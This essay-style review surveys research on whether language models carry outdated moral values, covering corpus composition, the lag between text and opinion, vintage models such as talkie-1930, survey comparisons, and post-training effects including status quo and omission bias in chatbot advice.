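A change in the mix of books can look like a change in morals. Suppose sermons and novels use "sin" 100 times per million words and technical manuals never use it. If manuals grow from 20% to 50% of the collection, the word's frequency falls from 80 to 50 uses per million, even if nobody's view of sin has changed. Google Books has this problem because its balance of fiction and non-fiction varies. COHA was designed to avoid it, so Charlesworth and colleagues repeated their analyses there and found mostly similar results.

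COHA still leaves out people who did not get published. Google Books holds an estimated 4% to 6% of all books ever published, and their writers probably came from a narrow social class. Google also took most of its older books from libraries, so pamphlets that no library kept are missing. Depending on the issue, these gaps can make past moral views look more old-fashioned or more advanced than they were. A campaigning minority with access to printers could be heavily overrepresented, while publishers who feared scandal could keep another minority's views out of print for decades.

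Some books also carry older attitudes into later decades. A reprint counts as new text, and so does a history written in 1980 about how people saw women in 1800.

Word meanings change too. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* gives the example of "gay", which meant cheerful or dapper early in the twentieth century and had its current meaning by the 1970s. As the word moved away from "merry" and towards the vocabulary of a stigmatised group, its score could have dropped sharply. A reader could mistake this drop for growing hostility to gay people, when earlier writers who used the word had mostly not been writing about them. In the *New York Times*, the words "social" and "equality" became less closely associated between 1855 and 1955, as writers stopped using "social equality" as a euphemism in discussions of racial segregation.

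The ratings of tone are a smaller worry. Most studies use present-day ratings because readers from 1800 can't be surveyed. Toney and Caliskan (2021), in *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*, found that the positive or negative associations of words unrelated to social groups were consistent over 200 years. But a word can often appear near negative words without being disliked itself. Hauser and Schwarz (2022), in *Company Words Keep*, point out that people rate the verb "cause" as neutral, although it usually appears with negative words. Similarly, a group could get a negative score because sympathetic writers mention it mainly when reporting crimes against it.

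### Does print trail opinion?

Text probably lags at least slightly behind changes in moral views, because books take time to write and publish, and people may write about an issue only once they have made up their minds. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (2021) compared people's survey answers with the views in their tweets, and suggests that the two differ partly because people wait to write until they have decided. It concludes that surveys can indicate where opinion is heading, while social media may reflect the most vocal opinions of the moment. But text could also change before most people's views do, since young people write much of what is online.

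The studies of historical text don't measure how long changes in people's minds take to reach print. Charlesworth and colleagues say that this delay may cause their results to underestimate real change, and they call for a comparison of books and surveys covering the same years. Ramezani and colleagues compared their scores with surveys and report that moral associations strengthened as public concern about the relevant issues grew. That result would fit text slightly behind public opinion, level with it, or slightly ahead of it. Over a longer period, the rebound in the use of moral words after about 1980 coincided with a rise in Americans' concern about traditional moral issues between the early 1980s and 2000. Both trends are too broad to show which came first.

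Newspapers can respond quickly to events. Garg and colleagues found that the association between Islam and terrorism in the *New York Times* strengthened after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and again after the attacks of September 2001. The moral relevance of political topics in the same newspaper rose in election years and fell afterwards. These shifts do not show that moral views changed as quickly, because reporters can cover an attack the next day without anyone's moral views having changed.

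Studies outside morality suggest that text and opinion are only moderately related even at a single moment. *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion* (2023) adapted BERT to the news that different audiences consume and compared its output with survey answers about COVID-19. The correlation was 0.46, versus 0.27 for BERT without that news. Albanese, Pinto and colleagues (2019) compared news coverage with opinion polls over time in *Analyzing Mass Media influence using natural language processing and time series analysis*. They found that the tone of the coverage was not enough to explain differences in the polls, but was more useful when combined with the topics covered.

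Using word vectors to look for a lag also has a deeper problem. *Echoes of Culture* (Charlesworth and Cunningham, 2024) compared attitudes towards a range of topics with the associations in text. The text matched implicit attitudes, which researchers infer from indirect tests such as how fast people pair words, but not the attitudes people stated when asked directly. The correlations with present-day implicit attitudes stayed strong across 200 years of books, so word vectors may pick up a part of culture that changes very little. If so, books and polls diverge because they measure different things, and the stable tone of books tells us little about how far print trails the views people state.

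A good test would compare text and surveys on the same issue, year by year. Let $y_t$ be the share of people who support same-sex marriage in year t, and $x_t$ the share of new writing on the subject that supports it. Using the stated position avoids the problems with tone. For each possible delay k, the researcher would calculate

$$r(k)=\operatorname{corr}(x_t-x_{t-1},\; y_{t-k}-y_{t-k-1})$$

If r(k) is highest at k = 5, text trails opinion by about five years. A peak at a negative k means that text leads. The formula uses yearly changes because any two series that rise for decades will be strongly correlated at almost every delay. Books, newspapers and forum posts would each need their own calculation, since their delays may differ.

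Issues on which opinion has reversed would be the most useful for measuring how far new writing trails opinion. *America's moral inflection point* notes that several long-running trends in Gallup's questions on moral acceptability have suddenly reversed in recent years. Support for same-sex marriage peaked in 2023, so if new writing trailed opinion by five years, support in that writing should keep rising until about 2028.

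The first claim concerns the whole stock of text, so it could be true even if new writing kept pace with opinion. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022. If support rose in a straight line and each year's writing matched public opinion, a collection with equal amounts of text from each of those years would show 49% support, which the public would have reached in 2009. If the amount of writing instead doubled every five years, newer text would dominate and the collection would show about 60%, the level of 2015. For that collection to match the public of 2022, writers would have had to be about 11 points more supportive than the public throughout.

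## Which period's values a model learns

A language model learns which words tend to follow a particular context, and most contexts carry signs of their period. It is most likely to continue a Victorian sermon as a Victorian would and a parenting forum post as a recent writer would. This makes it different from an average of everything in its training text, which is how people often picture it. If the training text shows 60% support for same-sex marriage, the level of American opinion in 2015, the model will not necessarily answer like an American of 2015.

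### How a prompt selects a period

For a model that fits its training text perfectly, the probability of a continuation x after a context c is

$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_k p(k\mid c)\,p(x\mid c,k)$$

Here k is a period, p(k|c) is the chance that text like c comes from that period, and p(x|c,k) is how often writers of that period continue c with x.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much context matters. Suppose 10% of the text about marriage is old and 90% is recent, and that 80% of the old text but only 10% of the recent text says a wife should obey her husband. Overall, 17% of the text favours obedience. Suppose also that the phrasing "Ought a wife to obey her husband?" is 50 times as common in the old text as in the recent text. Text with this phrasing then has about an 85% chance of being old, and a model asked the question this way answers yes 69% of the time. With a phrasing that is 50 times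 as common in the recent text, it answers yes about 10% of the time.

A user who writes the way people write now will therefore get answers based mostly on recent text. Older text should influence the answers more when the question has old-fashioned wording or when few recent writers have covered the subject.

Models have become much better at responding to clues about a text's period, but they can still fail to write in that period's style. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. A separate model that estimates when a passage was written dated most of the continuations to the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o twenty sample passages instead of one did not improve the results.

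*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 866 questions drawn from texts of 1831 to 1930, each with a description of who should be answering and when. The style of GPT-4o's answers was off from the target date by an average of 79 years, while GPT-6 Astra's was usually within about four. Social setting also mattered, as GPT-5.4's scores fell by 6 to 14 points when the researchers gave it questions with the wrong social settings.

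But a convincing style doesn't guarantee accurate values. Even the newest models exaggerated the differences between past and present. For instance, they made female characters too pious and used "thee" and "thou" where no novelist of the time would have. One possible reason is that the models learned partly from modern writing about the Victorians, which contains stereotypes.

### How old the training text is

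Most pretraining text is recent. According to the 2025 study, most of GPT-4o's training data came from the twenty-first century. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) adds that today's models all learned from the web, directly or through text that other models produced.

A model's stated training cutoff gives only the date of its newest text. *Dated Data* (2024) examined openly published training collections and found that a model's effective cutoff, the date its knowledge matches, can differ from the stated one. Developers often rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in successive snapshots, and a new snapshot contains a lot of older material. It can also include several versions of the same Wikipedia article. Software that removes duplicates often misses these because they differ in small details, such as citation numbers, so outdated versions outweigh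 the current one. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) still describes the gap between stated and effective cutoffs as a feature of modern models.

A rough sum, with assumed figures, shows what this could mean for values. Suppose the average piece of text is five years old at the training cutoff. (This would be true of a collection that had long been doubling in size every three and a half years.) The developer takes nine months to release the model and keeps it in service for a year. Averaged over that year, the text is

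$$5 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 6.25\ \text{years old}$$

Support for same-sex marriage rose by about 1.7 percentage points a year from 1996 to 2022. If each year's writing had matched that year's public opinion, text 6.25 years old would have understated current support by about 10.6 points. Few norms change that quickly. The median attitude in Rosenfeld's comparison moved 0.24 points a year, which would give a gap of 1.5 points.

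A model trained on past text can also be more supportive than the public. In May 2026 the average text would date from early 2020, when support was roughly 67% or 68% if it rose steadily between the Gallup polls of 2015 and 2022. Support in May 2026 was 65%, so a model that gave the average view of its text would have been two or three points above the public.

Faster releases would make little difference in this example. Replacing the model every three months would cut the average age of the text only from 6.25 years to about 5.9, because most of the delay comes from the age of the text at the cutoff. Giving more weight to recent text would lower the average more. If every new model has the same delays, the average age stays at 6.25 years instead of growing, so the values in the text lag by a constant amount.

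### Models trained only on old text

The clearest way to test whether models learn outdated morals from old text is to train one only on old text. Researchers call such a model a vintage model. Levine and colleagues built one of the largest, talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computation.

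It is hard to keep modern material out of such a model. Some later documents are mistakenly given earlier dates, and some old books have modern introductions. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some information about the Second World War and the United Nations. Training after pretraining also introduced modern influence. Levine and colleagues took the first sample conversations from sources such as etiquette and letter-writing manuals, but later used one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it.

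Luo and colleagues were stricter with their model, TypewriterLM. They trained the 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913. To teach it to answer questions, they used only sample answers whose words all appeared in a passage from the period, apart from a short list of common words such as "the". To check the cutoff, they measured how much probability various models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The vintage models assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's results stayed fairly flat across the centuries.

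These checks concern facts, and there is less evidence about morals. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the culture and values of its texts and can offend users. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes much smaller models, with up to 349 million parameters, trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish published from 1800 to 1918. These models reproduce the period's prejudices, including antisemitism. Old text can therefore pass on old morals, but a warning and a few samples don't show how closely a model's judgements match those of its sources.

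Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, studied talkie's moral verdicts more systematically. They turned 12 questions from old opinion polls into unfinished sentences, which the model had to complete with a verdict and then a reason. For example, a 1936 question about married women's work became a sentence about a wife who takes paid work although her husband earns enough for both of them. They sampled talkie's answers to each sentence many times and chose one clear completion, favouring the position it took most often. They did the same with GPT-5.5.

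They then randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to one of the two models. After a short conversation with the model, each person predicted its verdict and reasoning on four of the sentences, with up to three attempts at each and feedback in between. A language model scored the predictions from 0 to 5. People's best attempts averaged 4.43 for GPT-5.5 and 4.27 for talkie, so they found the 1930 model only slightly harder to predict. But high scores were likely for both models because people had up to three attempts with feedback.

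Talking to talkie lowered participants' rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good, from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7. In the GPT-5.5 group, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Many participants asked talkie about women's rights, race and homosexuality, and often pointed out that its answers supported equality in general but treated particular groups differently.

This is good evidence that people saw talkie's moral outlook as different from a modern model's, but weaker evidence that the age of the text caused the difference. The two models also differed in size, style and ability, and participants knew which was the 1930 model. Yakura and colleagues suggest using talkie's modern twin as a closer comparison. Choosing one completion per sentence also hid any disagreement among the writers of the time.

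*What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, raises the more basic objection that such models represent surviving texts rather than simulate the minds or populations of the past. Which texts survive, it argues, depends on who could write, what kinds of texts they wrote and what libraries kept. The paper separates claims about texts, public discourse and whole populations. For example, Talkie's answer about working wives may be good evidence of what was in print but poor evidence of what most wives thought.

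The objection limits what historians can learn from vintage models, but it matters less for whether a model absorbs the norms in its text. A model trained on old books would give users the morals of those books whether or not most people at the time shared them. The objection matters more for the size of any lag, which depends on how far the norms in the text differed from the public's to begin with.

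Talkie's sources end almost a century ago, whereas the worry about present-day models concerns a delay of a few years. Luo and colleagues describe existing models that could be used to test for such a short delay. These come in families with a separate cutoff for each year between 2000 and 2024, and researchers built them mainly to keep knowledge of the future out of financial forecasts. Comparing each model's answers about same-sex marriage with the polls would show how far its views trail its cutoff during a period of rapid moral change.

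### Comparing present-day models with repeated surveys

Three recent studies compared ordinary models with surveys that repeat the same questions every few years. The main source is the World Values Survey, which interviews people in dozens of countries in rounds called waves. Wave 4 ran from 1999 to 2004. Wave 7 began in 2017, and most countries had finished it by 2022.

The studies asked a model what percentage of people would choose each answer to a question. Two of them scored its reply with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set of percentages into another:

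$$W(p,q)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\left|F_p(j)-F_q(j)\right|$$

K is the number of answers on the scale, and F(j) is the share of people choosing answer j or a lower one. The distance runs from 0 (identical) to 1. In Bangladesh, the share of people calling army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018. "Very bad" was still the most common answer, but the distance between the two surveys is about 0.25, a very large change by this measure.

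*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared models' answers with survey responses to 75 questions that appeared in waves 5, 6 and 7. GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 both matched wave 7 best. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because recent text is easier to obtain and present-day people rate the models' answers. However, they tested only countries whose opinions the models already represented well, and models that match wave 7 best could still lag behind current opinion by several years.

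*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) covers 40 countries and four current models. It reduces ten survey questions to two scales. One runs from traditional values (religion, obedience, conventional family norms) to secular ones, and the other from a concern with economic and physical security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance and gender equality. The two scales form a map on which each country has a position for every survey wave, and so does each model's description of that country.

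When the prompt named a country but no year, the models placed it 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so this is fairly accurate. Averaged over all countries that had moved, the latest wave fitted best for every model. But country by country, an earlier wave was often closer:

| Model | Latest survey fits best | Average gap behind latest survey |
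|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | about 57% of countries | 4.5 years (0.67 waves) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | about 57% | 4.7 years (0.69 waves) |
| GPT-5.5 | 42% | 6.0 years (0.89 waves) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 7.0 years (0.97 waves) |

Daryani and colleagues conclude that the models lag several years behind. Their figures probably overstate the lag. The closest survey can only be the latest one or an earlier one, so any random error in placing a country counts as lag. Of the 40 countries, 26 had three surveys and 14 had four. Picking a survey at random for each country would select the latest about 30% of the time and give an average lag of about 1.2 waves. Claude's result is hard to distinguish from chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 1.25 waves. Gemini and Qwen did clearly better than chance.

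The direction of the errors is more informative because nearly every country had moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model stuck in the past should place countries too low on both scales. On self-expression, GPT, Claude and Qwen instead placed countries too high, by 0.04 to 0.12 units, and Gemini showed no bias. On the secular scale, GPT, Claude and Gemini placed countries about 0.05 units too low, while Qwen placed them too high. The models therefore seem level with the surveys or ahead of them on tolerance and gender equality, but all except Qwen seem slightly behind on religion and authority. Many of the latest surveys date from around 2018, though, so a model that looks slightly ahead of them may be up to date.

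*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) examines survey questions individually. It uses the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme to form 10,360 pairs, each covering one question asked in one country in an older and a newer year. The data span 72 countries from 1985 to 2022. Across six models, predictions made without a specified date matched the newest survey best in only 46% to 48% of cases.

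Saha and colleagues compared one model, Llama-3.3-70B, with random choice and found that it leaned slightly towards the newest survey rather than lagging behind. Where only two surveys existed, the newest fitted best in 55% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Where there were three or more, the figures were 36% and 31%. For the questions on which opinion had changed most, giving any of the six models the older year made its predictions more accurate on average, while giving it the newer year made almost no difference. This is what one would expect if the undated predictions were already closer to the newer attitudes.

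Together, the surveys do not show that models default to the values of a much earlier period. But they can't rule out a delay of around six years, as calculated above, because they are several years apart and the models' errors are too large.

The evidence that models understate change is much stronger. In ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models in Daryani and colleagues' study reproduced between 45% and 68% of the movement when given the survey years. They also rarely reproduced reversals. Six countries had clearly reversed direction, but only four of the 24 combinations of country and model showed both a sharp turn and at least half of the real movement. Saha and colleagues found that models' predictions for two different years were sometimes identical even when opinion had changed greatly between them. When the predictions differed, the typical model captured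 only 26% to 40% of the largest changes. Including a date in the prompt thus seems to change a model's prose more reliably than its estimate of what people believed.

Someone who asks a model how attitudes have changed may therefore think they have hardly changed at all. The problem varies by subject. Among questions where opinion had shifted substantially, the models predicted the right direction for 94% of those on family life in the International Social Survey Programme, but for only about half of those on democracy or social inequality. They also predicted large changes better in Western countries than in South and Southeast Asia or the Middle East and North Africa, although where attitudes had stayed the same, they were about as accurate in the Middle East as in the West.

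Daryani's and Saha's teams asked models to estimate other people's answers, which differs from giving advice. A model could correctly estimate that 40% of a country's adults disapprove of divorce and still advise a user as if nobody did. The models in all three studies had also been through post-training, so their answers cannot show what pretraining alone would have produced.

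## What values released models express

A model that comes out of pretraining with an outdated view of marriage will not necessarily express that view to users, because post-training changes which answers it gives. In a common version of this stage, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences as a score, r. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. If this training works perfectly, the log-odds of answer A over answer B become

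$$\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}=\log\frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)}+\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}$$

where p₀ is the pretrained model's probability and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the pretrained model expresses support for same-sex marriage 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If raters prefer supportive answers strongly enough to make the last term 3, the odds rise about twentyfold and the model expresses support 97% of the time. If they prefer opposing answers just as strongly, it expresses support 7% of the time. Post-training can therefore outweigh decades of text in either direction, and a model trained on the writing of a divided public can end up giving almost the same answer every time. But if raters have no preference between two answers, the last term is zero and the odds stay the same as in the pretrained model. This is most likely on questions that neither raters nor developers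 have thought about.

### Early measurements

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, the first large comparison of models' opinions with the American public's, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found a shift of this kind. They gave models about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Models that had only been pretrained were closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. One of them put more than 99% of its probability on approving of Joe Biden, a level of agreement no large group of Americans shows.

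Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison between countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. By default, an Anthropic model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

In *The Generation Gap*, Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) gave six models, including an early version of ChatGPT, questions from wave 7 of the World Values Survey, and ranked six age groups by how close their average answers were to each model's. In the United States and China, the younger groups were closest on most of the 13 topics, though not on happiness and well-being. The pattern was weaker in Ethiopia and Nigeria. On some questions, a model's answer was more extreme than any age group's. Liu, Maturi and colleagues think this could come from training on human preferences,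 and the equation above would produce such extremes.

A model's resemblance to young people matters for the question of lag because the average view gradually moves towards theirs as they replace older generations. A model that shares their views is therefore closer to a future average than to a past one, unless the young change their minds or the next generation disagrees with them. The study didn't compare the same models before and after post-training, so it can't show that post-training caused the resemblance. The models might also resemble the young because many online writers are young.

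All these models are now several generations old.

### Greener than the average German

Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, gave 31 American, European and Chinese models 17 questions about the environment from a German government survey that 2,552 adults had answered in 2024. Seven questions measure emotional concern, such as how people feel about the conditions they are leaving to future generations. The other ten measure how people think about nature and resources. Nineteen models scored above the German average on both sets of questions, and four scored below it on both.

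Most of the differences were modest, with 22 of the 31 models falling within one standard deviation of the German average, a range that covers about 68% of the population. The typical model therefore answered like a fairly green German rather than an activist. Neither model size nor country of origin made a clear difference, but both versions of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, scored among the six lowest.

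Some models also shifted their answers when a prompt began with a statement such as "I am a CFO", moving towards the attitudes they associated with that role. An assistant that adapts in this way does less to move its users towards the same views, since each hears something closer to what they already think.

### What post-training changes and what it leaves

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that post-training can set the direction of a model's opinions. It compared pretrained and post-trained versions of two models on multiple-choice questions about geopolitical scenarios. In Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, post-training multiplied the odds of favouring China by 25 or more (an increase in log-odds of about 3.2 to 3.4). In the French company Mistral's model, it divided those odds by 10 or more (a decrease in log-odds of 2.3 to 2.6). Explicitly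 instructing Qwen to be neutral removed less than half of its preference for China.

Other preferences seem to come from pretraining and survive post-training. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 4,442 opinion prompts and looked for cases where a model kept choosing the same answer although many were plausible. When they placed the same choice in a different scenario, only about a quarter of these preferences persisted. Those that did came from pretraining more often than the others, usually survived training on sample answers, and were harder to remove with further training or with prompts that asked for variety. So post-training may leave only the most stable inherited preferences in place. However, the study covers opinions in general, and stable preferences are not necessarily old-fashioned.

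The three quarters that disappeared are a reason to be cautious about every survey of models. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgements could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that some earlier findings about models' morals did not hold up. The German result is more credible because Kunkel's team excluded models whose answers depended on the order of the options, and varied the language and other settings.

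### An anchor with a recent date

If post-training determines what a model says about an issue, the model anchors users to the views that the people who did it held at the time. On some issues those views are ahead of average opinion. For example, support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's 2026 poll was 13 points higher among adults under 35 than among the public overall. A model as supportive as those younger adults would be almost eight years ahead of the public at the average pace of change between 1996 and 2022.

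Such a model would tend to speed up a rise in support and slow the present decline. It could hold back a rise only if it stayed in service until the public overtook it, which would take those same eight years at that pace, and developers replace their models much sooner. The delay could still build up if developers kept using the same ratings and written principles for each new model, though they can revise both.

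Models from different makers also express different values. If one person relies on Qwen to understand world politics and another relies on Mistral, their views may end up further apart than before, which is hard to describe as norms being held in place.

### Opinions and advice

People are more likely to ask an assistant for help with a decision than to ask it survey questions, and a model's opinions can influence its advice. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) put the same contested questions, 50 of them on public policy, to several models in different ways. Every model argued for an assigned side almost perfectly, whatever its own position. When a user asked for help with a real decision, the models followed the user's stated preference less, and their own opinions influenced the advice, much more in some models than in others.

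On this evidence, a model with newer opinions should also give somewhat newer advice. But advice is often about whether to change something that already exists, and models seem to have a separate tendency to favour whatever is in place, known as status quo bias. In 1988, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed that people were more likely to choose an option when it was described as the current arrangement. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) repeated one of their tests with models, using a choice about how to divide a transport budget between car safety and highways. Each of 24 simulated decision-makers was given the choice four times, each time with a different division described as the current one. All the models tested favoured the current division, though GPT-4o did so less than the others.

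### The same policy, old and new

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo published a much larger test, *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, in *Environmental Research Communications* in 2026. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one of the questions. A political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration if pausing would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause. If the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

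The researchers wrote 24 basic scenarios, combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three kinds of user and two phrasings. They ran each scenario with the trade-off set at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, once for a new policy and once for an existing one. This gave 4,800 prompts per chatbot and 28,800 responses from six chatbots. Another AI model sorted the responses into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

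The chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time when the policy already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. Each new policy was paired with a matching existing one, so in at least 36 of every 100 pairs, the chatbots must have clearly advised proceeding only when the policy was already in place. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation in answers, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

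The study also reports that the odds of a recommendation to proceed were 7.5 times higher for existing policies. The averages give a smaller figure:

$$\frac{0.70/0.30}{0.34/0.66}\approx 4.5$$

The most likely reason for the difference is that 7.5 compares like with like, for the same chatbot and the same kind of scenario, while 4.5 compares averages over very different cases. An odds ratio shrinks when probabilities are averaged first. These invented figures show how:

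| Trade-off | Proceed if new | Proceed if existing | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sacrifice | 57% | 91% | 7.5 |
| Large sacrifice | 11% | 48% | 7.5 |
| Average of both | 34% | 69.5% | 4.4 |

Existing status multiplies the odds by about 7.5 in both kinds of case. But a probability that is already high has little room to rise, so the averages move less than the odds in each row would suggest. The treatment of "unclear" answers could also explain some of the gap.

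In percentages, the advice to proceed was about twice as common. Neither odds ratio means that chatbots are that many times more likely to recommend an existing policy, although *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) reports the 7.5 that way.

The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) gives no figures for people answering the same policy questions, so it does not show that chatbots favour existing policies more than people do. People also favour what already exists. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), an experiment by Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, a large representative sample rated a town layout designed for walking and cycling. Half the participants read that the layout was already in place, and half read that it was planned. Those who thought it was planned rated the same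 layout lower, and this difference in description affected ratings more than whether participants regularly cycled or drove.

The rest of the Waterloo study had mixed results. It found no strong sign of status quo bias in the chatbots' recipes, 40% of which were vegetarian or vegan, or in their advice on home heating. Chatbots were more likely to recommend an electric car to someone whose old car was electric, but the researchers call this finding tentative. The study also compared the recommendations with car sales, which provide a rough human baseline. Chatbots recommended electric cars more often to a user in Norway, where most new cars are electric, than to one in Canada. In both countries, though, they recommended electric cars less often than people were buying them. One would expect this from models trained on writing about a fast-growing market that was several years old, but the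 sales comparison alone can't establish the cause.

### A preference for doing nothing

In the wind turbine question, keeping the policy is also the option that requires no action. People judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by failing to act, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested four models for this bias (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) and compared them directly with people, which the Waterloo team's policy test did not do.

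In the first study, the models and 285 people from a representative American sample answered 22 questions. Thirteen were moral dilemmas about subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, and nine set self-interest against the common good. The models endorsed inaction in the dilemmas more often than people did. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, notes that they did so whether or not acting would break a moral rule. For example, they were more likely than people to advise against legalising a controversial practice that would benefit public health. A second study with 474 people and a third with 491, which adapted everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, found the same bias.

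People and the models differed most on helping others. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a disliked job that helps many people.

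Cheung and colleagues also found that the models tended to answer "no" whether that meant acting or not acting. Asking about not doing something, rather than doing it, changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, compared with between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models. This tendency has little to do with keeping things as they are, because a model that answers "no" to both "Should I leave?" and "Should I stay?" favors staying in the first case and leaving in the second.

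The bias towards "no" may be fading or changing form. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas and found that the form of the question affected all of them. In some older models, the large apparent bias came almost entirely from the word "no" and the position of the options. Several of the newest models instead favoured the affirmative answer, whatever its label. Asking for a decision in free text, which is closer to how people seek advice, avoided most of these problems. Huang did not test whether the newer models still prefer inaction.

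To study that preference separately, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote each dilemma in two versions with opposite defaults. In one, a friend is waiting for permission to put down a badly injured deer. In the other, the friend will do it unless told to stop. Someone who thinks the deer should die says yes in the first case and no in the second, and someone who thinks it should live says the reverse. A model that says no both times has let the default decide. The share of the 218 dilemmas in which this happened varied a great deal:

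| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55% (12 billion parameters) | 30% (27 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 | 49% (8 billion) | 11% (70 billion) |
| Qwen3.5 | 27% (9 billion) | 17% (27 billion) |

Two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed the bias at rates of 45% and 6%. Gemini made the opposite error more often, recommending action in both versions of 23% of the dilemmas. Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas likely to expose the bias, and the average rate fell from 30% to 17% when they drew dilemmas at random from a wider pool. They compared the models only with each other, not with people. If larger models are less prone to the bias, the 2025 results could overstate it for today's leading assistants. Results for the two newer models in the Waterloo study suggest the opposite, though those models answered policy questions rather than dilemmas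 like the one about the deer.

### Where the preference comes from

Cheung and colleagues conclude that both biases probably arise when developers adapt models for use as chatbots. They tested whether models favour inaction because they learned from people who do. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained version, one adapted for chat, and Centaur, which was trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the version adapted for chat showed both biases strongly.

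Raters may object more to advice to act, which could go wrong, than to advice to leave things alone, and developers have reasons to avoid blame for what users do. Either would give cautious answers higher scores, and reinforcement learning would then make them more common. This could slow moral change even if a model were trained entirely on this year's writing.

The comparison covered only one model family. Pretrained models also tend to answer less consistently than chat models, which could hide a weak bias. The finding is still the best available evidence on the source and suggests that post-training can move a model's opinions forward while making its advice more cautious.

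### Small steps on the environment

The range of options a model suggests can also favour the status quo. A 2025 study by van der Ven and colleagues analysed what four chatbots proposed for nine environmental problems. The chatbots consistently suggested incremental measures over radical ones, according to the Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*. The researchers write in UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?* that the chatbots favoured measures such as wider use of sustainable technology and better public education. The chatbots blamed governments far more often than businesses or financial organisations, almost never used the term "environmental justice", and did not suggest rethinking economic growth.

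These accounts don compare the chatbots' answers with people's, which makes the results harder to interpret. Most politicians, and probably most environmental economists, would also propose better technology before an end to growth, so the chatbots may simply have reproduced mainstream views. If so, a user who asks what could be done about deforestation will get proposals that are already respectable and will have to look elsewhere for others. Chatbots could leave out minority positions on moral questions in the same way.

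### New opinions, cautious advice

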